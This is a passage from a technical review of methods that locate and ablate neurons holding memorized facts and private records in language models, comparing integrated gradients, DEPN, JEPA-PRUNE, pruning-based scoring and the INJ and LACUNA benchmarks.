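Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) partly defended the idea of knowledge neurons in *Knowledge Localization*, but dropped the assumption that each fact has a fixed set of them. They searched for neurons separately with each paraphrase of a fact and measured how many they found for more than one paraphrase. Using the method from the BERT study, they classed 44% of facts in GPT-2 as inconsistent, 60% in Llama 2 7B and 84% in Llama 3 8B. For the inconsistent facts in Llama 3, they found only about 3% of the neurons with more than one paraphrase.

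Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they erased neurons. Zeroing the weights of the neurons found with one prompt made Llama 3 fail on that prompt for 34% of the inconsistent facts, but on paraphrases for only 4%. Zeroing the neurons found with any of the prompts raised the failure rate on paraphrases to 40%, but also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues concluded that the neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which of them to use. If so, the paraphrase filter discards neurons that the model uses for a particular wording, along with the irrelevant ones.

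An edit can also fail because of redundancy. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) had earlier described pairs of neurons in multilingual models that work like the redundant pair in the previous section. Each neuron may also serve other facts, so deleting the pair can damage those too.

### Work since 2025

Researchers still use the BERT method. *GKnow* (2026) applies its formula, with the same 20 steps, to neurons behind factual gender and gender bias. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find and strengthen neurons for knowledge about social bias. Other recent studies dispute that neurons are the right unit, or that IG finds the right ones.

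In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2. They selected the neurons with their 2023 variant of IG, which replaces the zero baseline with activations from a prompt with one word masked. Ablating the selected features reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the reduction from ablating neurons. The two are not fully comparable, because these features came from the model's running state after a feed-forward block, and that state also carries information from attention and earlier layers. Features taken from inside the block had a slightly smaller effect, but still well above that of neurons.

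They also trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, and tried to erase them. After edits to neurons, the models failed on about 65% of the original questions but only 25% of rephrased ones, so much of the private information was still available under another wording. The edits also damaged a lot of other knowledge, and the models answered just 20% of unrelated questions correctly. After edits guided by features, the models failed on about 80% of the original questions and 70% of the rephrased ones, and answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly.

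*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) challenges what a high IG score means. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the 20 highest-scoring neurons were largely the same across facts, and eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Ablating the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "and", and that the facts come through attention. An IG score is an average along a path, so a neuron can score highly because it raises the answer's probability while the layer is mostly off, even if it lowers that probability at full activation. The test covered one layer of a small model and did not filter by paraphrase. Balogh leaves open whether the same is true of BERT, where the IG neurons for different relations hardly overlapped and ablating them lowered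 the probability of the answer.

Neurons may also be specific to something broader than one fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports neurons specific to a relation across many subjects, which fits the overlap Dai and colleagues found between the neurons for facts with the same relation. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons specific to a person or place. They ranked neurons by the strength and consistency of their response to prompts about the same entity, compared with their activity on generic prompts. This comparison removes neurons that are always active, which had spoiled the raw-activation ranking in the BERT study.

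In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying one neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama to 12% of its normal level but barely changed its recall of facts about Donald Trump. The method found similarly selective neurons for 131 of 200 entities, though the effects were weaker in the other six models. Almost all the candidate neurons in Qwen2.5-7B were in the first six layers, whereas the BERT neurons were mostly near the top. A single neuron can therefore strongly affect recall, but it may give access to everything the model knows about a person rather than to one fact.

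### From a fact to a recited sequence

An edit erases a fact only if the model stops giving the answer under every wording, but it can stop verbatim recitation by disrupting one wording, even if the model keeps the information in the passage. Neurons that affect only a single query are therefore an obstacle to erasing facts but might be useful targets for removing a memorized sequence. Niu and colleagues' finding that neurons encode patterns of words is also less of an objection to locating memorized text, because a recited passage is a pattern of words.

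How to interpret an ablation result depends on the length of the output. Suppose a model gives each of the 48 tokens in a passage a probability of 0.98, and ablation reduces each probability by 29%, to about 0.70. The average loss rises from 0.02 to 0.36. If the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, the chance of producing the whole passage falls from 38% to less than one in ten million. With greedy decoding, however, the model still reproduces the passage perfectly, because every correct token remains the most likely one.

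The grammar result is a more serious problem for recited text than for facts. If a memorized passage contains plural nouns, BERT's plural neuron or one like it can receive a high IG score, and there are no paraphrases to filter it out. Ablating it would make the model worse at plurals in other text.

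## Private records in fine-tuned models

Organizations often fine-tune a language model on their own emails, support logs or case files, and the model can memorize the names and phone numbers in them. Since 2023, researchers have used IG to find and ablate neurons behind such records. In some later work, they also score a copy of each record without its private details as a control. This can filter out general-purpose neurons, as paraphrases do when researchers look for neurons behind facts.

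A private record has features of both a canary and natural prose. The digits of a phone number are as hard to guess as a canary, but they follow ordinary phrases such as "Contact me at". A name is easier to guess, because many people share first names and surnames. If IG works better on random strings than on repeated stories, phone numbers should be easier to remove than whole sentences.

### DEPN: phone numbers in BERT

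In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT on the Enron corpus, a public collection of more than 500,000 company emails. They chose 20 phone numbers and 20 names that the model had memorized, along with 100 random sentences. For each record, they ran IG with 20 steps on the probability of the private tokens. They then counted how many records gave each neuron a high score and ablated the neurons with the highest counts. For the phone numbers, they ablated 200 of BERT's 36,864 neurons.

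A phone number spans several tokens, so its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The paper's final formula divides each token's gradient by that token's probability, which gives the gradient of a logarithm:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{P(y_i \mid X)}\,\frac{\partial P(y_i \mid X)}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \log P(Y \mid X)}{\partial w}$$

Here $Y$ is the private sequence, $y_i$ is one of its tokens, $X$ is the surrounding text and $w$ is a neuron's activation. On a logarithmic scale, a rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand counts as much as a rise from one in a thousand to certainty. Chang and colleagues average plain probabilities, so the first rise adds almost nothing to their score. The logarithm therefore gives more weight to neurons that the model needs to make any sensible prediction, and such neurons probably matter for other text too.

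The researchers measured how much the models leaked phone numbers using *exposure*, which is log₂ of the number of possible sequences minus log₂ of the true sequence's rank. If a model ranks the true number first among a million, the exposure is about 20 bits. For names, they used the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1/rank over the correct tokens. The table also includes a model trained with differential privacy, which limits each training example's influence and adds noise.

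| | BERT without the emails | Fine-tuned BERT | After ablation | Trained with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers, exposure in bits | 1.58 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 3.12 |
| Names, MRR | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Random sentences, perplexity | 10.05 | 2.30 | 3.67 | 8.82 |
| Held-out emails, perplexity | 25.23 | 3.07 | 3.11 | 5.43 |

Ablation reduced the exposure of the phone numbers by about 6 bits, so an attacker would need roughly 60 times as many guesses. It had little effect on the model's performance on other emails and took less than 5% of the fine-tuning time. Differential privacy protected the numbers much better but reduced performance more. The result for names is hard to interpret because an MRR can't exceed 1 under the paper's formula.

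The sentences probably required ablating more neurons than the numbers did. In *DEPN for BERT*, the notes to the study's code, flamewei123 recommends ablating 10 to 200 neurons for phone numbers and names, but 200 to 500 for random text. This fits the expectation that ordinary sentences depend on more of the network, though it is a rule of thumb for one small model.

In a comparison that started from an exposure of 15.54 bits, ablating random neurons lowered exposure to 12.48 bits, and ablating the same number of neurons chosen by IG lowered it to 9.78. Random ablation therefore produced slightly more than half of the reduction, without any measurable rise in perplexity. Choosing neurons by IG lowered exposure by a further 2.7 bits, which means that finding the private text would take about 6.5 times as many guesses. The single-token method from the BERT facts study came close to IG, at 10.75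 bits.

The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. Exposure fell by 1.8 to 2.8 bits with the training phrase "Contact me at" and two close variants, but by only 0.2 to 0.5 bits with "Call me at", "My phone number is" and "You can call me at". Wu and colleagues describe the method as robust to different prompts because exposure fell for all of them, but an attacker who changed the phrase would avoid most of the reduction. Similarly, ablating the neurons for one wording of a fact often left other wordings intact.

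*A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) places DEPN among "locate-then-unlearn" methods and rates this group high for both robust forgetting and preserved utility. The results with other phrases and with more records do not fit that rating well.

### One set of neurons for many records

With 20 phone numbers, ablating 200 neurons reduced exposure from 15.74 to 9.78 bits. Exposure started lower with 1,000 numbers because the model had memorized many of them only weakly, but even ablating 2,000 neurons reduced it just from 8.32 to 8.03 bits, while perplexity on held-out emails rose from 3.07 to 3.81.

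Voting may be part of the reason, because a neuron that matters only for one person's number gets one vote and ranks below a neuron that contributes a little to many numbers. The selection therefore favors neurons that help BERT produce phone numbers in general. This may suit a company that has to protect a whole database, but it is a different task from localizing a single sequence.

Ablating a shared set of neurons can also make other records easier to extract. The same group applied DEPN to a small GPT-2 model in *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), using the 22 phone numbers with the highest exposure to choose the neurons. None of the 22 became more exposed, but 977 other numbers in the dataset did. When the researchers used all 93 memorized numbers instead, 842 unmemorized ones became more exposed. Their remedy, APNEAP, adds synthetic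 private records written by GPT-4 and shifts the neurons' activations instead of setting them to zero.

Shared edits made with other methods can also damage a model. Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa*, used a version of ROME to remove passwords from a model fine-tuned on customer-support messages. They averaged the edit over all the passwords and applied it to one layer. The number of recoverable passwords fell from 37 to 0, but the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of Wikipedia text fell from 40% to 10%.

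### Neurons shared across languages

Private details that a model learns in English can often be retrieved in Chinese, as other facts can. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 4,434 synthetic texts containing the jobs, phone numbers and email addresses of invented people. They fine-tuned two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B on the English texts only, then asked questions such as "What is the email address of ...?" in six languages. For email addresses, Llama 3.2 3B had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.56 in English and 0.54 in Chinese. The model may have guessed some of them, since an address such as hiroko_sasaki@outlook.org mostly repeats the person's name.

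The researchers scored neurons with IG separately in each language. They marked a neuron as active for a prompt if its score was above 10% of the highest score, and selected neurons that were active for a large share of the prompts, typically about half. They called the neurons selected in all six languages *privacy-universal* and the rest *language-specific*, so even a neuron selected in five languages would count as language-specific. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 1,754 universal neurons and between 327 and 412 language-specific ones for each language. Most neurons of both kinds were in the last layers.

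Ablating both kinds of neurons reduced leakage more than DEPN did, with a similar loss of model performance. The figures below are averages across the six languages for the records most likely to leak.

| | MRR before | MRR with DEPN | MRR with both kinds ablated | Perplexity before | Perplexity with DEPN | Perplexity with both kinds ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 22.71 | 25.82 | 25.39 |
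| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 16.92 | 18.45 | 17.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 16.23 | 17.55 | 17.76 |

Ablating the universal neurons had the largest effect of any single group, but there were four to five times as many of them as language-specific neurons. Per neuron, ablating the language-specific group had a larger effect than ablating the universal group in all three models.

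As in the BERT study, ablating random neurons produced a substantial share of the reduction. When Dong and colleagues ablated 2,000 neurons, the average reduction in MRR from random sets was about 35% to 56% of that from IG sets, depending on the model. For Japanese prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, the random set reduced MRR slightly more than the IG set did.

The selection rule also excludes neurons that serve only one person's record, because it requires a neuron to be active for many people. Every prompt about email addresses uses the same question, so a neuron that responds to the question itself could pass as easily as one that helps recall the answer. Comparing languages removes neurons for a particular vocabulary from the universal set, but it leaves neurons for answering questions about contact details.

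### Scoring against a control input

One can separate private details from their context by running the same calculation on a copy of the record without the details and comparing the two scores. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) bases a method called JEPA-PRUNE on this idea. The method also replaces the probability of the private tokens with the distance between two models' representations.

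Both models share one frozen pretrained network, and each adds its own small set of trained weights. The *private model* trains on the original records. The *public model* trains on copies in which made-up words replace the private details, so that "Parker" becomes "Tavomi". It is also trained with a joint-embedding predictive (JEPA) objective to predict the representation of a record with masked details from the representation of the same record with made-up details. The public model learns the style and subject matter of the records without seeing the real names. It serves only as a reference, and the organization deploys the private model after removing some of its neurons.

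For a record $x$, let $\tilde{x}$ be a copy in which labels such as [FIRSTNAME] replace the private details. The quantity that IG divides among the neurons is

$$J(z) = 1 - \cos\big(h_{\text{private}}(z),\, h_{\text{public}}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $z$ is either $x$ or $\tilde{x}$, and $h$ is a model's internal state at the last token. $J$ is 0 when the two states point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers scale whole blocks in 20 steps, at every token position, so the scores in a block add up approximately to its effect on $J$. They score attention blocks as well as feed-forward blocks, and count each coordinate that enters a block's final weight matrix as a neuron.

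Each neuron then has a score $C_i(x)$ on the record and a score $C_i(\tilde{x})$ on the control copy. Subtracting one from the other would favour neurons with large scores on both, so the method divides by their combined size:

$$S_i = \frac{C_i(x) - C_i(\tilde{x})}{|C_i(x)| + |C_i(\tilde{x})| + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is the median of $|C_i(x)| + |C_i(\tilde{x})|$ over all neurons for that record. It keeps neurons with negligible scores from ranking highly by chance.

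Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2, in thousandths of a unit of $J$. A general-purpose neuron scores 9.0 on the record and 8.0 on the control copy, and a more specific neuron scores 0.6 and 0.1. The general-purpose neuron has the higher IG score and the larger difference, 1.0 against 0.5. But its specificity is only

$$\frac{9.0 - 8.0}{9.0 + 8.0 + 0.2} \approx 0.06, \quad\text{compared with}\quad \frac{0.6 - 0.1}{0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2} \approx 0.56$$

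for the specific neuron. The method flags neurons with a positive IG score on the record and a specificity of at least 10% of the highest for that record. If the highest is 0.9, the threshold is 0.09, so the method flags the specific neuron and leaves the other alone. It repeats this for up to 100 records and ablates the neurons that it flagged most often.

IG here explains why the private model represents a record differently from the public one, but only indirectly why it outputs a name. A neuron could change the state at the last token without helping the model produce the name earlier in the text. Ablation tests are therefore needed to determine whether the selected neurons matter for leakage.

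### What the ablation tests found

Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested five models on European court cases (ECHR), Yelp reviews and the synthetic dataset ai4privacy, with 5,000 training records from each. In their inference test, an attacker hides a name in a training record and checks which of 50 candidate names makes the record most probable under the model. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. As a control, they randomly ablated the same number of neurons in each layer, with the same split between attention and feed-forward blocks.

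The table gives the attacker's accuracy after ablating 1.6% of the neurons, except for DEPN, which often selected fewer. The numbers in brackets are the factors by which ablation raised perplexity on unseen text.

| Model and dataset | Before | Random | JEPA-PRUNE | DEPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ai4privacy | 49.2% | 29.6% (1.02) | 6.6% (0.89) | 2.0% (145) |
| Mistral 7B, ECHR | 59.5% | 53.5% (1.03) | 33.9% (0.99) | 6.0% (26) |
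| Gemma 2 2B, ai4privacy | 40.9% | 21.6% (1.15) | 8.6% (0.86) | 3.0% (258) |
| Gemma 2 2B, ECHR | 48.5% | 40.2% (1.06) | 26.3% (1.16) | 3.3% (128) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ECHR | 36.2% | 36.2% (1.04) | 28.2% (1.11) | 4.3% (2,560) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ai4privacy | 12.0% | 6.0% (1.11) | 4.7% (1.79) | 2.7% (1,942) |

JEPA-PRUNE reduced the attacker's accuracy by a factor of up to 7.4 (for Mistral on ai4privacy). Perplexity rose by at most 16% in three of the five models, but by more in the two smaller Llama models. On Yelp reviews, it rose about 12-fold in Llama 3.2 1B, and 55-fold when the researchers ablated only half as many neurons. The larger set contains the smaller one, so ablating the extra neurons must have undone some of the damage, which no score that adds up separate contributions would predict.

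The difference between IG and random ablation is clearer in the extraction test, in which the attacker samples text from the model without a prompt and collects names that appear in the training records. For Gemma on ai4privacy, JEPA-PRUNE reduced the number of extracted names from 474 to 59, while it was 489 after random ablation. On the court cases, JEPA-PRUNE reduced the number from 126 to 9, and random ablation reduced it to 80. Recall, the share of training names that the attacker obtains, fell by a factor of up to 13.9.

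The ranking was also informative when very few neurons were ablated. Ablating 125 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, or 0.08% of the total, reduced accuracy on ai4privacy from 12.0% to 7.0% and raised perplexity by less than 1%. Randomly ablating ten times as many neurons left accuracy at 10.3%. With larger sets, the advantage in this model disappeared. Randomly ablating 3.2% of the neurons reduced accuracy more than ablating 1.6% with JEPA-PRUNE, and damaged the model less.

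After JEPA-PRUNE, Gemma's perplexity nearly doubled on the ai4privacy training records but fell by 14% on unseen records. The model had trained on the same 5,000 records ten times, so the ablation probably reversed some overfitting. This gain could hide damage to other abilities, so a perplexity ratio below 1 does not prove that the ablation was harmless.

### Why DEPN broke the models

DEPN left less leakage than JEPA-PRUNE in every row of the table, but it raised perplexity at least 26-fold. A model this damaged can't rank names much better than chance, so the low leakage doesn't show that DEPN found the right neurons. In Llama 3.2 1B, editing only about 50 neurons with DEPN raised perplexity on Yelp reviews 756-fold. Those neurons had high IG scores for private tokens because the model depends on them for almost any text.

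This collapse is not typical of DEPN. In the cross-lingual study, DEPN raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B by only about 14%, whereas Shaaban and Elmahallawy report a more than 1,400-fold rise for the same model on ai4privacy. They had to adapt the method from BERT, and chose to score the negative log-likelihood of the private tokens and to scale activations at all positions. The collapse probably occurred because the logarithm gave most of the credit to neurons that keep the model from failing completely when the rest of the block is nearly off. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also note that a few neurons with very large activations can dominate IG scores.

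The comparison therefore supports using a control input but does not isolate its effect, because JEPA-PRUNE also differs from DEPN in the quantity it scores and the blocks it searches. None of the ablation studies removes only the control. One replaces the labels with a single mask symbol in both the reference and the control. Leakage stayed similar, but perplexity rose by 15% instead of 10%. When only the reference used the mask, perplexity rose by 36%, probably because some neurons scored highly for responding to the mismatch between the reference and the control.

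### Names in general or particular names

JEPA-PRUNE selected neurons using 100 records that were separate from the 301 records in the inference test. The selected neurons therefore affect names in records that IG never scored. This is useful for protecting a database, but it is evidence against treating those neurons as the location of any single record.

For Gemma, the sets selected from 50 and 100 records shared only about half their neurons, yet ablating them reduced the attacker's accuracy to similar levels, 10.3% and 8.6%. Many different sets apparently work, so ablation alone cannot show which of them, if any, holds the memorized names. Finding out would require a test in which the storage location is already known, such as LACUNA.

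The selected neurons seem to be specific to people's names. In Llama 3.2 1B, ablating them cut accuracy for names from 12.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy for organizations stayed at about 34% and accuracy for locations fell only from 15.5% to 13.3%. Results on unseen records suggest that the neurons handle names in general. Ablating 3.2% of Gemma's neurons lowered its perplexity on the non-private tokens of unseen ai4privacy records by 18%, but raised its perplexity on all tokens by 4%. The model must therefore have become worse at predicting the private details in those records.

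A placeholder such as [FIRSTNAME] is a weak control here because it leaves no real-looking name in the text, so a neuron that responds to any name can still pass. A stricter control would replace the name with another name. Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) did this in *PATCH*, using a variant of IG that scores the connections between parts of a network instead of neurons. They compared phrases such as "Mr. John Smith" with copies that said "Mr. Heidi Smith", and made similar swaps for locations and nationalities.

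In the six models Hughes and colleagues tested, the high-scoring connections for names, locations and nationalities overlapped by only 23% to 50%, while their attention heads overlapped by 54% to 96%. A head can therefore help recall several kinds of private detail through different connections, which may be why ablating neurons for one kind can disturb another. The researchers then removed the high-scoring connections shared by all three kinds. In GPT-2 Medium, this reduced the share of private details that an attacker could extract from 8.5% to 1.2%, while perplexity rose from about 9 to 10. APNEAP reduced the extractable share by only about 1 to 3 percentage points across the models. But even with the stricter control, PATCH removes connections that serve many records, and its results do not show where a model stores any one of them.

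## Sentences injected into known weights

Nobody knows where a pretrained model stores a given text, so researchers cannot check a ranking of neurons against the true location. Ablation and editing are only indirect checks. In the experiments on private records, ablating very different sets of neurons had similar effects, and Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed far from the location a localization method identifies.

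*LACUNA* points out that using one attribution method's top neurons as the answer key would be circular. If the key were the 500 neurons with the highest IG scores, IG would get a perfect mark even if the text were stored elsewhere. For the key to be independent, the experimenter must choose the storage location before training the model on the text.

### The INJ benchmark

Chang and colleagues did this in a test called INJ, for injection. They used 156 sentences, each defining something that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had trained only on text released before 2021, so they could not have memorized the definitions already. For each sentence, the researchers followed these steps:

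1. Take a fresh copy of the pretrained model and choose 1% or 0.1% of its value vectors at random, from all layers.
2. Train only those vectors on the sentence, with every other weight frozen, until the average loss is below 0.05.
3. Run a localization method on the trained copy and select the same percentage of neurons in every layer.
4. Count how many of the trained vectors belong to the selected neurons.

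A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% for each correct token, and the model reaches it with only the first token of the sentence as its prompt. Each value vector belongs to exactly one neuron, so finding the trained vectors is the same task as finding their neurons. If $\Gamma$ is the set of injected neurons and $\hat\Gamma$ is the set that the method selects, the score is

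$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|\Gamma \cap \hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, 0.1% of the value vectors is 524. Selecting 0.5% of the neurons in each layer gives about 2,600 neurons, and a random selection of that size would include only two or three of the 524.

### Four rival methods

Chang and colleagues compared IG with four other ways of scoring neurons. The simplest, *Activations*, multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector and averages over the suffix:

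$$A(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|h_{i,t}|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

This is the size of what the neuron adds to the block's output, regardless of whether the addition makes the correct token more or less likely.

*Zero-Out* ablates the neurons one at a time and scores each by how much the loss on the sequence rises. It measures each neuron's effect exactly, but it can give two redundant neurons a score of zero, as in the earlier example.

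The other two methods come from network pruning, which makes models smaller by removing parts they can do without. *Slimming* multiplies each activation by a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1. All the mask values start at 1, and the method then trains them, with the model's own weights frozen, to minimize

$$\ell + \lambda\sum_i m_i$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the memorized sequence and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every mask value towards zero, so a neuron keeps a high value only if the model needs it to reproduce the sequence. The final mask value is the neuron's score.

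Slimming leaves many masks at intermediate values such as 0.4, although an ablated neuron is completely off. *Hard Concrete* reduces this mismatch by drawing each mask value at random during training, from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1:

$$\hat m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log m_i\Big)\right)$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $m_i$ is now a positive number that the method learns, and a small $\beta$ pushes the draws towards 0 and 1. The method then stretches the draws to the range −0.1 to 1.1 and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so many draws are exactly 0 or 1. Its penalty is the expected number of neurons with a nonzero mask. The neuron's score is $m_i/(1+m_i)$, which is the probability that a draw exceeds one half. For example, a neuron with $m_i = 9$ has a score of 0.9.

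### Recall on four models

The table shows each method's recall when Chang and colleagues injected each sentence into 0.1% of the value vectors and selected 0.5% of the neurons in each layer.

| | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 93.7% | 68.0% | 86.7% | 82.3% |
| Slimming | 94.4% | 69.5% | 73.9% | 71.0% |
| Zero-Out | 90.9% | 31.9% | 26.6% | not run |
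| IG | 84.8% | 29.7% | 30.2% | 39.6% |
| Activations | 51.5% | 30.6% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Random | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

IG did far better than chance on every model, but the smallest model was the only one where it found most of the injected neurons. On Pythia 6.9B it found about 208 of the 524 neurons, while Hard Concrete found about 431. The gap between IG and the pruning methods was statistically significant in nearly every comparison.

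Chang and colleagues conclude that IG outperforms Activations overall, but in the table Activations did better on both Pythia models. Activations also did better on these two models when the researchers selected only 0.1% or 0.2% of the neurons. IG did better when they injected the sentence into 1% of the vectors and selected 1% or 2% of the neurons. Its advantage over Activations, a much simpler method, therefore depends on how many vectors the sentence is injected into.

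Much of the difference between the small GPT-2 and the larger models may come from the number of injected vectors. 0.1% of the vectors is 307 in GPT-2 XL but only 37 in the small model, so each of those 37 has to store a large part of the sentence. When Chang and colleagues injected sentences into 1% of the small model's vectors, or 369, and selected 5% of its neurons, IG's recall fell from 84.8% to 49.9%. For both recall figures, the selection was five times as large as the injected set.

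When IG selected only as many vectors as had been injected, its recall at the 0.1% ratio was 53.5% on the small GPT-2 and between 13.8% and 29.3% on the other models. These figures slightly understate the quality of the ranking because the injected vectors are scattered at random, so some layers contain more of them than the method is allowed to select. Even a perfect ranking would miss about a tenth of them in Pythia 6.9B and nearly a quarter in the small GPT-2.

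Selecting the highest scores across the whole model removes this limit, but it lowered IG's recall from 29.7% to 6.0% on GPT-2 XL and from 39.6% to 28.9% on Pythia 6.9B. Chang and colleagues found that all the methods gave higher scores to neurons in the bottom layers, so ranking neurons across the whole model selected almost none from the top layers. This bias is a good reason to rank neurons within each layer.

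The results were stable when the researchers repeated the test on the small GPT-2. IG's recall was 83.9% with a new random choice of vectors and 84.1% on a larger set of 328 sentences.

### Why IG missed so many neurons

Numerical error is an unlikely explanation. Chang and colleagues tried between 20 and 300 steps for the integral and found no improvement in IG's performance.

Some of the missed neurons may have had nothing to do with the sentence. The rate at which the loss changes with a value vector is

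$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_i} = \sum_t h_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_t}$$

where $o_t$ is the block's output at position $t$. If a neuron's activation is close to zero throughout the sentence, its value vector has almost no effect on the loss, however much training changes it. The benchmark still counts that neuron as part of the correct answer. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the chosen weights may not contribute. But Hard Concrete found 82% of the injected neurons in Pythia 6.9B, and it has little reason to keep an idle neuron, so idle neurons cannot account for most of IG's misses.

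A more important reason is that the benchmark tests for the neurons the injection changed, whereas IG scores how much each neuron contributes to the output. The definition of the Gamma variant contains the phrase "also known as", which the model could complete before the injection. The neurons behind that ability raise the probability of the correct tokens, so IG should score them highly, but the benchmark counts them as errors. The results for Zero-Out fit this explanation. Zero-Out measures the real effect of ablating each neuron, and its recall on GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B was about as low as IG's.

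Chang and colleagues suggest that the pruning methods did better because they mask many neurons at once, while the other methods consider each neuron individually. This is true of Zero-Out, but IG scales all the neurons in a layer together. The more relevant difference is probably that IG scales one layer at a time and leaves the others fully active. INJ scatters each sentence across all the layers, so the rest of the model may still predict the right token when one layer is turned off. The scores in that layer then add up to very little. Hard Concrete and Slimming learn the masks for all layers together, so they can detect this redundancy.

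The strong performance of Activations may be a side effect of the injection. Making a model recite a whole sentence by changing only 0.1% of its value vectors probably requires large changes, which would tend to make those vectors longer, while the frozen vectors keep their original length. Because Activations includes the length of the value vector in its score, it could pick out the injected neurons without measuring their effect on the sentence. If so, its advantage should shrink on text that a model memorized in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues' deletion benchmark, which uses such text, is consistent with this, since IG ranks above Activations at erasing the text from Pythia 6.9B.

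### Running times

Chang and colleagues also timed the methods on a single GPU, using one memorized sequence in Pythia 6.9B with a 48-token suffix. The last column shows these times multiplied by 500, roughly the number of sequences in their deletion benchmark.

| | One sequence | 500 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.3 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Slimming | 12 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| Hard Concrete | 1 minute | 8 hours |
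| IG | 43 minutes | 15 days |
| Zero-Out | 8.5 hours | 177 days |

At 640 gradients per token, IG needs 30,720 gradients for this sequence. The pruning methods update the masks for every layer at once, using the loss on the whole suffix. But both were sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and penalty strength, which the researchers had to tune on a few sequences for each model. IG needed little tuning by comparison.

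### How injection differs from ordinary training

INJ tests whether a method can find a sentence in weights the experimenter chose, but not where the model would have stored it if every weight had been free to change. In ordinary training, the model might use neurons that already respond to similar text, or weights outside the feed-forward blocks. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) traces verbatim memorization to short-range attention connections in the last layers. INJ can't store a sentence there because it trains only value vectors in the feed-forward blocks.

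The training is also unusual because it uses a single sentence. In pretraining, a model has to learn each text without getting much worse at billions of others, but nothing in INJ's training discourages the model from reciting the definition whenever it sees the first token. *LACUNA* criticizes Chang and colleagues for not balancing the injection with general language modelling. The injected sentence may therefore be easier to separate from the model's other abilities than a passage it memorized in pretraining.

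These differences make it hard to generalize from a high INJ score to ordinary text. A low score is more informative because it shows that a neuron can rank highly for a sentence without having learned it. In the larger models, this was true of most of the neurons IG selected, even when it selected no more neurons than had been injected.

### LACUNA

*LACUNA*, released in July 2026, makes the training more realistic. It continues the pretraining of two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on about 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining data and 3.4 billion tokens of texts and questions about 1,200 invented people. The invented details include email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

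The researchers divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the model's weights, with no overlap. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. The model therefore had to keep predicting ordinary text while it learned the private details, and its scores on general tests barely changed. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorized enough details to be useful. INJ could use a much smaller share because each copy of the model had to learn only one sentence.

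LACUNA tests *unlearning* methods, which change a trained model's weights to remove information. Each method must remove details about the people in three groups while keeping details about those in the other three. The researchers measured how well the changes matched the assigned weights with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random weight inside the correct set has a higher score for change than a random weight outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They calculated several AUCs for each method and reported the most favourable.

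The researchers did not test IG. The three existing methods they tested were SimNPO, AlphaEdit and MemFlex. SimNPO trains the model against the answers it should forget without trying to locate them. AlphaEdit edits feed-forward layers that earlier tracing studies identified as important for facts. MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the model where the information to forget and the information to keep diverge. The researchers also added an oracle, OracleGrad, which is given the correct set of weights and can change only those. The table gives the results for removing email addresses from the 7-billion-parameter model. MMLU tests general knowledge.

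| | AUC | Correct tokens, details to forget | Correct tokens, details to keep | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

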